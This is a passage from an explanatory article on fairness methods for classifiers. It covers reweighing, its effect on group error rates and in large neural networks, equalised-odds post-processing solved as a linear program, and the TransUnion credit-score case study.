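A multiplier below 1 makes positive predictions rarer in the group with the higher base rate, including among people who are positive. Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated populations of 10,000 people, some of whom had a condition that the classifier was supposed to detect. The condition affected 10% of Group B and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of Group A, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. They simulated each of the six combinations 3,000 times.

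They trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of each dataset, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees (random forest and gradient boosting) and a small neural network. All six had the group as an input and used a threshold of one half. The results below are for the simpler version of logistic regression unless another classifier is named.

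When the groups had different rates of the condition, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when Group A had the higher rate and from 3.8 to 1.7 when it had the lower rate. The gap did not close because the weights correct only for the overall difference in odds between the groups. When Group A had the higher rate, its members had about twice the odds of having the condition as members of Group B with the same other features. The overall odds differed only by a factor of 1.4 (rates of 13.5% and 10%), because many people's other features already made the condition almost certain or almost impossible. Correcting for that factor leaves another factor of about 1.4 in place.

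The false negative rate, the share of true cases that the classifier misses, changed more. When Group A was a minority with the higher rate of the condition, reweighing raised the group's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%. That means 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The difference between the groups' false negative rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three-quarters of this apparent improvement in fairness came from missing more cases in the minority, and the rest from missing fewer in the majority.

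Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier in every combination. In a population with 2,000 minority members and 8,000 majority members, the figures correspond to about 16 more missed cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. Anyone who looked only at accuracy and the gap between the groups would conclude that reweighing had improved fairness without any drawback.

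The extra missed cases depended strongly on the size of the group with the higher rate.

| Group with the higher rate | Rate in this group and the other | Odds multiplied by | Rise in false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the population | 13.5% and 10% | 0.77 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half the population | 13.5% and 10% | 0.85 | 3.6 points | 48 |
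| Half the population | 10% and 7% | 0.84 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| Four-fifths of the population | 10% and 7% | 0.93 | 2.0 points | 20 |

Small groups shift most because the weights pull every group towards the overall rate, which a large group largely determines. With a minority at 13.5% and a majority at 10%, the overall rate is 10.7%. The majority is already close to that rate, so the minority has to shift further. The effect also depends on how many of a group's true cases have probabilities close to the threshold, where a small shift is enough to change the prediction. Of the two groups that each made up half the population, the one with a 10% rate lost more true positives, although the multipliers were nearly equal, because more of its true cases were close to the threshold.

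The same arithmetic helps a small group whose rate is lower than the majority's. When Group A was a minority with a 7% rate, reweighing lowered its false negative rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0. Only 15% of the narrowing in the gap between their false negative rates came from missing more cases in the majority. Whether reweighing helps or harms a minority therefore depends largely on whether the minority's rate is below or above the overall rate.

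The other classifiers mostly followed the same pattern. When the minority had the higher rate, the false negative rate rose by between 3.9 points with gradient boosting and 6.2 points with the second version of logistic regression. With the decision tree, the gap in this case was only 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points afterwards, to the minority's disadvantage. A firm that applies reweighing without first measuring each group's error rates could create a disparity in this way.

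Ionescu and colleagues list several limits of their simulations. The other features were unrelated to group membership, so a classifier could distinguish the groups only through the group column. Medical models often leave out race, and reweighing may then have a different effect because it would work through proxies. The simulations also had only two groups, one threshold, a few group sizes and no missing data. Every label was accurate, but in practice doctors may have under-recorded a group's cases. A higher predicted risk for that group could then correct an error. The figure of 82 missed cases therefore applies only to these simulations, but the formula for the multiplier gives good reason to expect the same direction of change elsewhere.

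### When a neural network fits every example

All these results assume that the weights influence the classifier, which is not always true. Reweighing has no effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single most similar training record, because doubling a record's weight does not change its label. Large neural networks can be almost as insensitive to weights. Weights make some training mistakes count more than others, but a network with enough parameters to classify every training example correctly makes no mistakes to trade against one another.

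Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, demonstrated the problem with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks on 5,000 pictures of each, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. They ran each weighting nine times and took the majority vote as its prediction. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test picture. Runs that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time.

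The reason lies in how such networks reduce their training error. Suppose a network already classifies an example correctly. With the usual measure of error, the example still contributes roughly e^(−cm), where m measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary and c is the overall scale of the network's outputs. A weight of W turns this contribution into

W × e^(−cm) = e^(−(cm − ln W)).

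Larger outputs always reduce the error a little more, so c keeps growing as training continues. Even for a weight of 256, ln W is only about 5.5, which becomes negligible next to cm. For simple linear models, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side, whatever the examples' weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of Byrd and Lipton's findings in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

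*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training that minimises the average error.) Its simplest proof concerns a linear model trained with squared error that has more parameters than training examples. Each training step moves the parameters by some combination of the examples' features, and only one point that such steps can reach fits every label exactly. The weights affect only the route to that point. In a small test with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, weighted and unweighted training reached the same parameters.

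Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can restore the influence of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably. Byrd and Lipton had found that L2 regularisation, a common penalty, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They considered this remedy awkward because the strength of a fairness correction would then depend on a setting that people choose for other reasons.

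More recent work has examined when weights remain useful. An experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect faded on photographs, though weights did help traditional models with imbalanced data. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training, using a network trained on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150 and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually reached the same solution.

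Stopping the training early might therefore keep the benefit of the weights. Zhai and colleagues were sceptical, because even early stopping had brought no significant improvement over ordinary training in earlier tests on real applications. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* explains why the order of learning changes, but does not show how much a practitioner would gain.

Another approach is to retrain only the last layer of a large network, so that few parameters have to fit many examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that weights still work in this setting but have to be larger than usual. They look for the weight that equalises the error rates of two classes, one of them rare. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 80/20, or 4, but with one parameter for every five examples, their formula for a simplified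 model gives 7. No weight can equalise the error rates once the number of parameters per example exceeds twice the rare class's share of the data. The study balances classes rather than combinations of group and label, but Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework also covers groups.

An alternative is to discard examples from the larger groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites earlier findings that this can help small groups in very large models, where giving those groups extra weight fails. Unlike changing an example's weight, removing it changes which points the network has to fit. But discarding also leaves fewer examples per parameter, and Stromberg and colleagues found that weighting works better than discarding when the last layer has fewer parameters than there are examples.

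People who fine-tune large models now treat the penalty on parameters as part of the reweighting method. *STaR-DRO* (2026) increases the weights of groups on which the model does badly, and recommends choosing the strength of the penalty to suit those weights. It also recommends using the weights only after a first round of ordinary training, because early errors are a poor guide to which groups are hard. Kamiran and Calders' weights depend only on counts, so early errors do not affect them.

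For the loan and census data typical of fairness research, the fading effect of the weights is probably a minor concern. People with nearly identical records often have different outcomes, and a small model cannot fit them all. The neural network that Ionescu and colleagues used had about 700 parameters for 7,000 training records, and reweighing changed its error rates almost as much as those of logistic regression. The concern is more serious for large networks that learn from images or text.

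### Other ways to choose the weights

Kamiran and Calders' formula uses counts of records, so it cannot handle a protected attribute such as age in exact years, or an outcome such as a crime rate, where a given value may occur only once in the data. Xi and Yu replace the counts with densities, which measure how crowded the data are around a given value. They estimate a density either from the number of records within a fixed distance of the value or by drawing a smooth curve through the data. The weight is the density of the attribute times the density of the outcome, divided by their joint density. With two groups and two labels, the method gave exactly the same results as ordinary reweighing.

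Xi and Yu used these weights to predict crime rates in the US communities that Kamiran and Calders studied, with the percentage of Black residents as the protected attribute. They measured how much a prediction reveals about that percentage once the true crime rate is known, where zero means it reveals nothing. The weights reduced this figure from 0.205 to between 0.011 and 0.013, but the model then explained about 53% of the variation in crime rates, down from 63%. Their method did better on this measure than three earlier ones, but those were designed for other fairness criteria, so the comparison favours the new method.

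Another line of work gives different weights to records with the same group and label. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one record were removed, without retraining it. The method estimates how removing each record would affect the model's errors in the disadvantaged and favoured groups, and treats a record as suspect if its removal would benefit the disadvantaged group more. It then reduces the weights of suspect records, either by the same amount for all or by a separate amount for each, within limits on how much the model's performance may suffer.

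Yang and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets. With logistic regression and individual weights, it reduced the gap in positive predictions by 54% on average. They did not compare it with Kamiran and Calders' weights. The closest alternative they tried gives every combination of group and label the same total weight, as Yu and colleagues do. With a small neural network, this simpler scheme came closer to equalised odds than the influence-based weights on three of the seven datasets, including the US census data, but it lost more accuracy. On the census data, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3% with the simpler scheme and to 84.1% with the influence-based weights.

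One can also keep a single weight for each combination of group and label but search for better values. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, did this with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of weights and repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful ones. They compared the evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders' weights and with equal weights on eleven datasets. The benefit of evolving the weights depended strongly on the choice of fairness measure and was clearest when the goal was demographic parity. The search has to train a model for every set of weights it tries, whereas Kamiran and Calders' formula needs only one pass through the data to count the records.

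## How does the equalised-odds adjustment work?

In its simplest form, the adjustment overrides some of a trained classifier's decisions at random. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor because it depends only on the model's output, the person's group and chance.

A firm needs past cases with known outcomes to work out how often to override the classifier's predictions. For a yes-or-no classifier and two groups, eight counts of people are enough, one for each combination of group, outcome and prediction, as in the earlier loan table. The firm could therefore compute the adjustment from these totals, without access to individual records.

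### Four probabilities

Suppose two groups each have 1,200 people, of whom 600 are truly positive and 600 truly negative. The classifier has a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60% in Group A, and rates of 30% and 80% in Group B. (The bank in the loan table had the same rates, but its groups had unequal base rates.) The classifier makes 300 mistakes in each group, an error rate of 25%. In Group A, most of the mistakes (240) are rejections of positive people, while in Group B, most (180) are acceptances of negative people.

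A derived predictor can distinguish only four kinds of people here: those the classifier accepted and those it rejected, in each of the two groups. Four probabilities therefore describe it completely. For each group, let p₁ be the chance that an accepted person stays accepted, and p₀ the chance that a rejected person becomes accepted. The new error rates are

new true positive rate = p₁ × (old true positive rate) + p₀ × (1 − old true positive rate),

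new false positive rate = p₁ × (old false positive rate) + p₀ × (1 − old false positive rate).

The same p₁ and p₀ appear in both lines because the firm cannot tell who is truly positive among people in the same group with the same prediction. If it accepts some of Group A's rejected people, it will accept positive and negative people in the ratio found among all those rejected, 240 to 540.

Each pair of error rates is a point on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the true positive rate up the side. A perfect classifier is at the top left corner, (0, 1). Setting p₁ and p₀ to zero or one gives four points for each group.

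| What the firm does | p₁ | p₀ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every decision | 1 | 0 | (0.10, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.80) |
| Reverses every decision | 0 | 1 | (0.90, 0.40) | (0.70, 0.20) |
| Accepts everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

These are the corners of a quadrilateral. By choosing probabilities between zero and one, the firm can reach any point inside it but none outside. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both quadrilaterals.

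Every point on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) belongs to both quadrilaterals, but these points are useless because decisions there are random and ignore the classifier. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, the firm can always do better if its classifier has any predictive value. With two groups, both quadrilaterals contain the diagonal and extend above it, so they must also overlap above it.

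### The linear program

The firm wants the common point with the lowest expected cost. As Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, write it, this cost is

The expected cost of errors per person is (false positive rate) × (cost of a false positive) × (share of people who are truly negative) + (1 − true positive rate) × (cost of a false negative) × (share who are truly positive).

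Both error rates are weighted sums of the four probabilities, with fixed weights, so the loss to be minimised is too. Requiring the groups' error rates to match gives two linear equations in the same probabilities. Minimising a weighted sum subject to linear equations is a linear program, a standard problem that free software solves almost instantly at this size.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the program out for the case where both kinds of mistake cost the same. Each of the four probabilities gets a coefficient, the number of truly negative people of that kind minus the number of truly positive ones. This is how many mistakes the firm would add by accepting all of them instead of rejecting them all. For Group A, the coefficient is 60 − 360 = −300 for accepted people and 540 − 240 = +300 for rejected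 people. In Group B, they are 180 − 480 = −300 and 420 − 120 = +300. The program is then to minimise

−300 p₁(A) + 300 p₀(A) − 300 p₁(B) + 300 p₀(B)

subject to

0.6 p₁(A) + 0.4 p₀(A) = 0.8 p₁(B) + 0.2 p₀(B) (equal true positive rates),

0.1 p₁(A) + 0.9 p₀(A) = 0.3 p₁(B) + 0.7 p₀(B) (equal false positive rates),

with all four probabilities between zero and one.

This problem is small enough to solve graphically. The upper edge of Group A's quadrilateral runs from (0.10, 0.60) to (1, 1), and the firm moves along it by accepting some people the classifier rejected. Group B's upper edge runs from (0.30, 0.80) down to (0, 0), and the firm moves along it by rejecting some people the classifier accepted. The two edges cross at (0.25, 0.667).

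No other common point does better than the crossing. Moving up and to the right follows Group A's edge, where the true positive rate gains 4 points for every 9 points added to the false positive rate. Moving down and to the left follows Group B's edge, which lowers the true positive rate by 8 points to take 3 off the false positive rate. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and there are as many positive people as negative, either move adds more errors than it removes.

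To reach the crossing, the firm keeps all its acceptances in Group A and also accepts one in six of the people it had rejected there (130 of 780, of whom 40 are truly positive and 90 truly negative). In Group B, it keeps all its rejections and also rejects one in six of the people it had accepted (110 of 660, of whom 80 are truly positive and 30 truly negative). For each new person it would reject in Group A or accept in Group B, the firm reverses the decision at random with a probability of one in six.

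| | Original classifier | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: positive people accepted | 360 | 400 | 360 |
| Group A: negative people accepted | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Group A: error | 25% | 29.2% | 25% |
| Group B: positive people accepted | 480 | 400 | 360 |
| Group B: negative people accepted | 180 | 150 | 135 |
| Group B: error | 25% | 29.2% | 31.25% |

Error rises from 25% to 29.2% in both groups. The firm now accepts 550 people from each, so demographic parity holds as well, but only because the base rates happen to be equal.

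If both kinds of mistake cost the bank in the loan table the same, this point is also the best one for it. Its expected number of wrong decisions rises from 43 to 57.5 out of 200. The earlier discussion of that bank gave both groups a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80%, which would be better, but that point lies outside Group A's quadrilateral. The bank could reach it only by relaxing its standard for the weaker group, which requires knowing which rejected applicants came close to approval.

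The best common point depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of error. With half the people positive, (0.25, 0.667) is best as long as a false positive costs between 0.44 and 2.67 times as much as a false negative. If the ratio exactly equals one of these limits, several solutions tie; Awasthi and colleagues note that the program need not have a unique solution. Above 2.67, the cheapest way to satisfy equalised odds is to reject everybody. Suppose a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative. Without the constraint, the firm would keep using the classifier for Group A but reject all of Group B, because too many of the classifier's acceptances there are false positives. Under equalised odds, it would minimise its costs by rejecting Group A too. So although an informative common point provably always exists, a firm may not want to use it.

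### Dropping one of the two conditions

Equal opportunity removes the equation for false positive rates from the program. The groups then need only the same true positive rate, which is their height on the graph. In the example, the optimal solution leaves Group A's predictions unchanged and randomly rejects a quarter of the people the classifier accepted from Group B. This lowers Group B's true positive rate from 80% to 60% and its false positive rate from 30% to 22.5%.

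Average error is 28.1%, lower than the 29.2% under equalised odds, as expected with one fewer condition. But all of the added error is in Group B, which loses 120 correct acceptances, compared with 80 under equalised odds.

The result also depends on the groups' sizes. If Group A made up less than a third of people, the firm would do better to leave Group B's decisions unchanged and accept half of the rejected people in Group A. That would raise Group A's true positive rate to 80% and its false positive rate to 55%. The equalised-odds solution depends on group sizes only through the overall share of positive people, so it would not change here.

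### From decisions to scores

The firm accepts one in six of Group A's rejected people at random, without knowing which were borderline. If it has the scores behind the predictions, it can do better by moving the threshold.

Each threshold gives one pair of false positive and true positive rates. Lowering the threshold traces out the ROC curve from (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive decision, to (1, 1), where everybody does. Each group has its own curve. A higher curve means that the score separates positive from negative people more accurately in that group, not that more people in the group are positive.

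Suppose that three possible thresholds for Group A have the following error rates:

| Threshold for Group A | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (in use now) | 10% | 60% |
| Middle | 20% | 80% |
| Lenient | 50% | 100% |

Suppose also that Group B's current threshold, at (0.30, 0.80), is the best one for that group, and that Group B's curve lies below Group A's throughout.

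The firm can mix two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each person. The resulting error rates lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points, so mixing can bridge any dent in a group's curve. Above the diagonal, the group can then reach any point on or below the bridged curve. This region is called the convex hull, and it replaces the quadrilateral. Under equalised odds, the common point has to lie in every group's hull, so the best available trade-offs follow whichever group's bridged curve is lowest at each false positive rate.

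In the example, Group B's curve is lower throughout, so the best common point is Group B's best point, (0.30, 0.80). Error is then 25% in both groups instead of 29.2%. Equalised odds now adds no error compared with the original decisions, but Group A's error is 5 points higher than the 20% that the middle threshold on the score would give.

Group B needs no randomness, since the common point is on its curve. For Group A the point lies below the curve, and no single threshold leads to it. Hardt and colleagues' solution is to use two thresholds. People above the higher one always get a positive decision, people below the lower one never do, and everyone in between has the same fixed chance p. For Group A, the strict and lenient thresholds with p = ½ are suitable:

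false positive rate = 10% + ½ × (50% − 10%) = 30%,

true positive rate = 60% + ½ × (100% − 60%) = 80%.

The randomness deliberately makes decisions about Group A less accurate, so that they match decisions about Group B.

### Why equal opportunity can use fixed thresholds

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, but not the same false positive rate. If the curves are continuous, a horizontal line at any true positive rate crosses each of them, and the threshold at the crossing gives that group the required rate. Moving further right into the hull would only add false positives, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. In the example, the firm would use the middle threshold for Group A and the present one for Group B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 80%, and each would be at its own best threshold.

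The best target rate is easy to find because, as the true positive rate increases, the total loss falls to a single minimum and then rises. Hardt and colleagues use ternary search, which compares the loss at two trial values, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

The score must be continuous for a threshold alone to reach any chosen rate. A yes-or-no prediction is in effect a score with only two values, so no threshold could take Group B from 80% to 60%, and the firm had to reject at random a quarter of the people it had accepted from that group. A score with only a few levels has the same problem to a smaller degree.

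A classifier can also satisfy equalised odds without randomness if the groups' curves cross at a good point. Unless the curves coincide, this is unlikely with three or more groups, because all the curves would have to pass through the same point. When the curves do coincide, the same point may correspond to a different threshold in each group. Reweighing therefore satisfies equalised odds when people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both groups, because the groups then share a curve and the weights shift each group's threshold to the same point on it.

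### Allowing a small gap

A firm may accept error rates that are nearly equal. Cruz and Hardt allow both rates to differ by up to r between any two groups, and show that the best solution can still be found by solving a linear program.

1. Give each group its own point, which has to lie in that group's hull. With a finite number of past cases the hull is a polygon, so this condition is a list of linear inequalities.
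2. Require that, for every pair of groups, the false positive rates differ by at most r, and the true positive rates too.
3. Work out the overall false positive rate as an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many of the truly negative people belong to each group. Do the same for the true positive rate with the truly positive people.
4. Minimise the expected cost at these overall rates.

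When r = 0, the program reduces to finding one point common to all groups. A larger r lets each group's point move back towards the best one for that group.

If the firm has only the yes-or-no predictions, permitting a gap of 5 percentage points means changing one in eight of the relevant decisions instead of one in six, and error falls from 29.2% to 28.1%. Some randomness remains until the permitted gap reaches the original 20 percentage points, because the classifier has only one useful point and two trivial ones, and reaching anything between them requires randomness. If the firm has the score, a permitted gap of 10 percentage points removes the randomness, because Group A can use its middle threshold, at (0.20, 0.80), while Group B stays at (0.30, 0.80).

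Cruz and Hardt show the same thing in their own example, where a gap of 5 points is enough to put every group's point on the edge of its hull. They published the program as a package called error-parity. They say popular packages had previously lacked an efficient way to allow a gap, so people usually applied the adjustment in its strictest form. A firm that objects mainly to the coin tosses should probably try a small gap first.

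The approach also extends to several criteria at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) adds predictive parity, which requires the share of accepted people who are truly positive to be the same in every group. This condition isn't linear, because the share is a ratio whose denominator depends on the decisions. It becomes linear if one fixes a target value for the share and requires every group to be close to it. Jiang and Dobriban solve the program for each target value in a grid and keep the best solution.

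They then look for a way to reach the chosen points that changes few decisions. One of their two methods starts from ordinary thresholds and replaces the decision with a coin toss for a random fraction of people. In the example, Group A could use the middle threshold for five-sixths of its members and accept the remaining sixth with a probability of 80%, whatever their scores. This also reaches (0.30, 0.80). Compared with using the middle threshold for everyone, it changes about 8% of the decisions in the group, while the coin toss between the strict and lenient thresholds changes 20%. However, it makes everyone's decision depend partly on chance. Even a person with the highest score in the group would have a one in thirty chance of rejection, whereas the two-threshold method would always accept them. Jiang and Dobriban suggest that future work could limit the randomness to part of the population.

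The method was tested on COMPAS, a set of risk scores that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and on census income data with five groups. The target was a gap of at most 5 points in approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and predictive parity, and the average gaps were 3 to 7 points. After the thresholds had moved, about 6% of the COMPAS decisions and 3% of the income decisions needed a random change. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the income data. Even a search that used the test labels to find the best possible adjustment reached only 62% and 69%, so almost none of this loss came from the method itself.

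### The credit-score case study

Hardt and colleagues applied their method to 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850 and are meant to predict credit risk. They used race as the protected attribute, with four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). A person counted as a defaulter if they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months.

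US lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best interest rates. At that score, 82% of people did not default on any account. Hardt and colleagues therefore imagined a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. For such a lender, a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. They computed the most profitable thresholds under each of five rules.

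| Rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, at the score where 82% repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone, where 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, so that the same share of repayers qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with a random decision in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, so that the same share of people qualify | 69.8% |

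The race-blind rule cost the lender almost no profit, but Black people who would repay were much less likely to qualify under it than white or Asian people who would repay. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for demographic parity.

Equalised odds cost the lender 19.8% of its profit, almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores were most accurate for white people, and equal opportunity lets the lender profit from that accuracy by refusing more of the white applicants who would default. Under equalised odds, the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group for which the scores work worst. It therefore lends more cautiously, and people in all groups who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan. Even a group with 1% of the customers can make classification less accurate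 for the other 99%, whereas under equal opportunity a small group costs the lender little. Hardt and colleagues regard this as an incentive to collect better data on small groups.

Many pairs of thresholds would satisfy equalised odds, and Hardt and colleagues chose the pairs with the fewest people between the two thresholds. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) published a set of thresholds for the same credit data, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They looked for the common point closest to perfect prediction, not the most profitable one, so the imaginary lender would use different thresholds.

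| Group | No loan below | Always a loan from | Chance of a loan in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | – |

The Hispanic group has the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so its rule uses only one threshold. The rule for Black applicants is close to a single threshold at 23.5, but anyone who scores between 23.5 and 85 has a 2.8% chance of being refused. White applicants face the most uncertainty, since everyone who scores between 25 and 50 has a 50% chance of getting a loan.

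Small and colleagues object that applicants with almost identical scores can have very different chances of approval. They propose letting the chance rise gradually with the score between the two thresholds, which must also change so that the error rates still match. In their tests, this left each group's accuracy within 0.02 percentage points of the coin-toss version. A lender who wants equalised odds can therefore avoid the flat coin toss with almost no loss of accuracy.

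The profit figures come from a simplified case in which the outcome is a default on any account. This was much more common than default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would have defaulted on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader outcome because it shows the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity more clearly. The profit figures also depend on the break-even rate of 82%.

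The ranking of the rules by profit can also change. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. Its two groups of customers are equally likely to repay but have different distributions of scores. In this simulation, demographic parity is slightly more profitable than equal opportunity. Unequal base rates probably made demographic parity so expensive in the real credit data.

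## Are the two methods optimal in theory?

The equalised-odds adjustment uses only a person's group and the model's output. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the output is a perfect score, no method can do better, even one that also uses income, credit history and everything else on file. With yes-or-no predictions or a poor score, however, the adjustment can fail badly. Reweighing is optimal only in special cases.

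### Why a perfect score is enough

A perfect score in this sense, called Bayes-optimal, gives each person the true chance of a positive outcome among people with the same group and recorded features. A lender who has this score can adjust it to get a classifier at least as good as any other that satisfies equalised odds, including one trained to be fair. This is true however the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake. It is also true for equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other criterion that depends only on people's groups, outcomes and predictions.

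The proof takes an arbitrary rival classifier and imitates it using the score alone:

1. Take any classifier that satisfies equalised odds, however complicated its use of the features.
2. For each applicant, note only the group and the score, and draw a stand-in at random from the people in that group with that score.
3. Give the applicant the decision that the rival would make for the stand-in.

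Suppose the rival approves 40% of the women whose score is 0.7. The imitation also approves 40% of them, though generally not the same ones. Because the score is perfect, 70% of these women repay whatever their other features are, so 70% of the approved women repay in both cases. The same holds at every score in every group, so the imitation has the same true positive rates, false positive rates and losses as the rival. The imitation is a derived predictor because it uses only the score, the group and chance, so the best derived predictor must be at least as good as the rival.

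If the score is imperfect, other features may still separate repayers from defaulters among people with the same score, and the rival can exploit this. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage with a measure called the conditional Kolmogorov distance. For one group and one outcome, such as women who repaid, it compares the share of people above a threshold on the actual score with the share above the same threshold on the perfect score. The distance d is the largest such difference over all thresholds, groups and outcomes. The best adjustment of the actual score then has an expected loss of at most

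(loss of the best equalised-odds classifier) + 2√2 × d.

If d is 0.05 and no mistake has a loss above 1, the extra loss is at most 0.14. If the best fair classifier misclassifies 20% of people, the guarantee therefore allows the adjusted classifier to misclassify up to 34%. Nobody can compute d for a real score, because the perfect score is unknown. The bound is mainly a reason to make the score as accurate as possible before adjusting it.

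### An example where the adjustment is no better than a coin flip

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the adjustment does as badly as possible even though an accurate and fair classifier exists. Half of all people are truly positive. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and a single yes-or-no feature matches it 90% of the time. Among people with the same outcome, the feature and the group are unrelated. In a population of 10,000, the counts are as follows.

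| Group | Feature | Positive people | Negative people | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4,275 | 25 | 99.4% |
| A | No | 475 | 225 | 67.9% |
| B | Yes | 225 | 475 | 32.1% |
| B | No | 25 | 4,275 | 0.6% |

A model trained to minimise classification errors predicts the more common outcome in each row. It therefore predicts "positive" for everyone in Group A and "negative" for everyone in Group B, ignoring the feature. Its overall error rate is only 5%, but its false positive and false negative rates each differ by 100 percentage points between the groups.

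The prediction then reveals only a person's group, so the adjustment cannot use it to tell positives from negatives within a group. To satisfy equalised odds, the adjustment must accept people in both groups with the same probability. Half of them are positive, so it is wrong half the time whatever that probability is. Predicting "positive" for everyone with the feature also satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, but its error is 10%.

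The example is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorem, which starts from the Bayes-optimal score. Woodworth and colleagues start from the Bayes-optimal yes-or-no classifier, which cuts every probability at one half and so gives the same answer for 99.4% and 67.9%. A lender who keeps the four probabilities can accept exactly the people with the feature by setting a threshold of, say, 80% for Group A and 20% for Group B.

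How a model is trained therefore matters even if the firm intends to fix the model's decisions later. Training with squared error, or any other strictly convex measure of error, encourages accurate probabilities. The hinge loss used in support vector machines, a common kind of classifier, penalises only predictions that are not on the correct side by a sufficient margin. Woodworth and colleagues show that it leads to the same failure as counting errors.

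Reweighing solves this example. In Group A, a positive record gets a weight of 0.53 and a negative record a weight of 10. The people in Group A without the feature then count as 250 positives and 2,250 negatives, so even a model trained only to minimise errors predicts "negative" for them. By symmetry, it predicts "positive" for people in Group B with the feature. The model trained on the reweighed data therefore predicts "positive" for everyone with the feature and "negative" for everyone without it, which gives the 10% error.

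This is the special case discussed earlier, in which reweighing achieves equalised odds, and it does so with the lowest possible error. If a classifier has equal error rates in both groups, its overall error depends only on those rates and the overall shares of positive and negative people. Reweighing leaves those shares unchanged, so such a classifier has the same error on the weighted data as on the original. The best such classifier on the weighted data is therefore also the best on the original.

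### When the model itself is too simple

Keeping the score does not help if the score is poor. In another example, Woodworth and colleagues use the same population but let the model use only one column of data. Training to minimise squared error selects group membership, so everyone in Group A gets a score of 0.95 and everyone in Group B gets 0.05. The best score the adjustment can then produce is a constant 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. A model that used the feature instead would give scores of 0.9 and 0.1, have a squared error of 0.09 and satisfy equalised odds without adjustment.

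The premise that the score is accurate fails here. Its conditional Kolmogorov distance from the perfect score is 0.9, so the bound gives no guarantee. The same can happen when a penalty or a cap keeps the model's coefficients small, as is common when data are limited.

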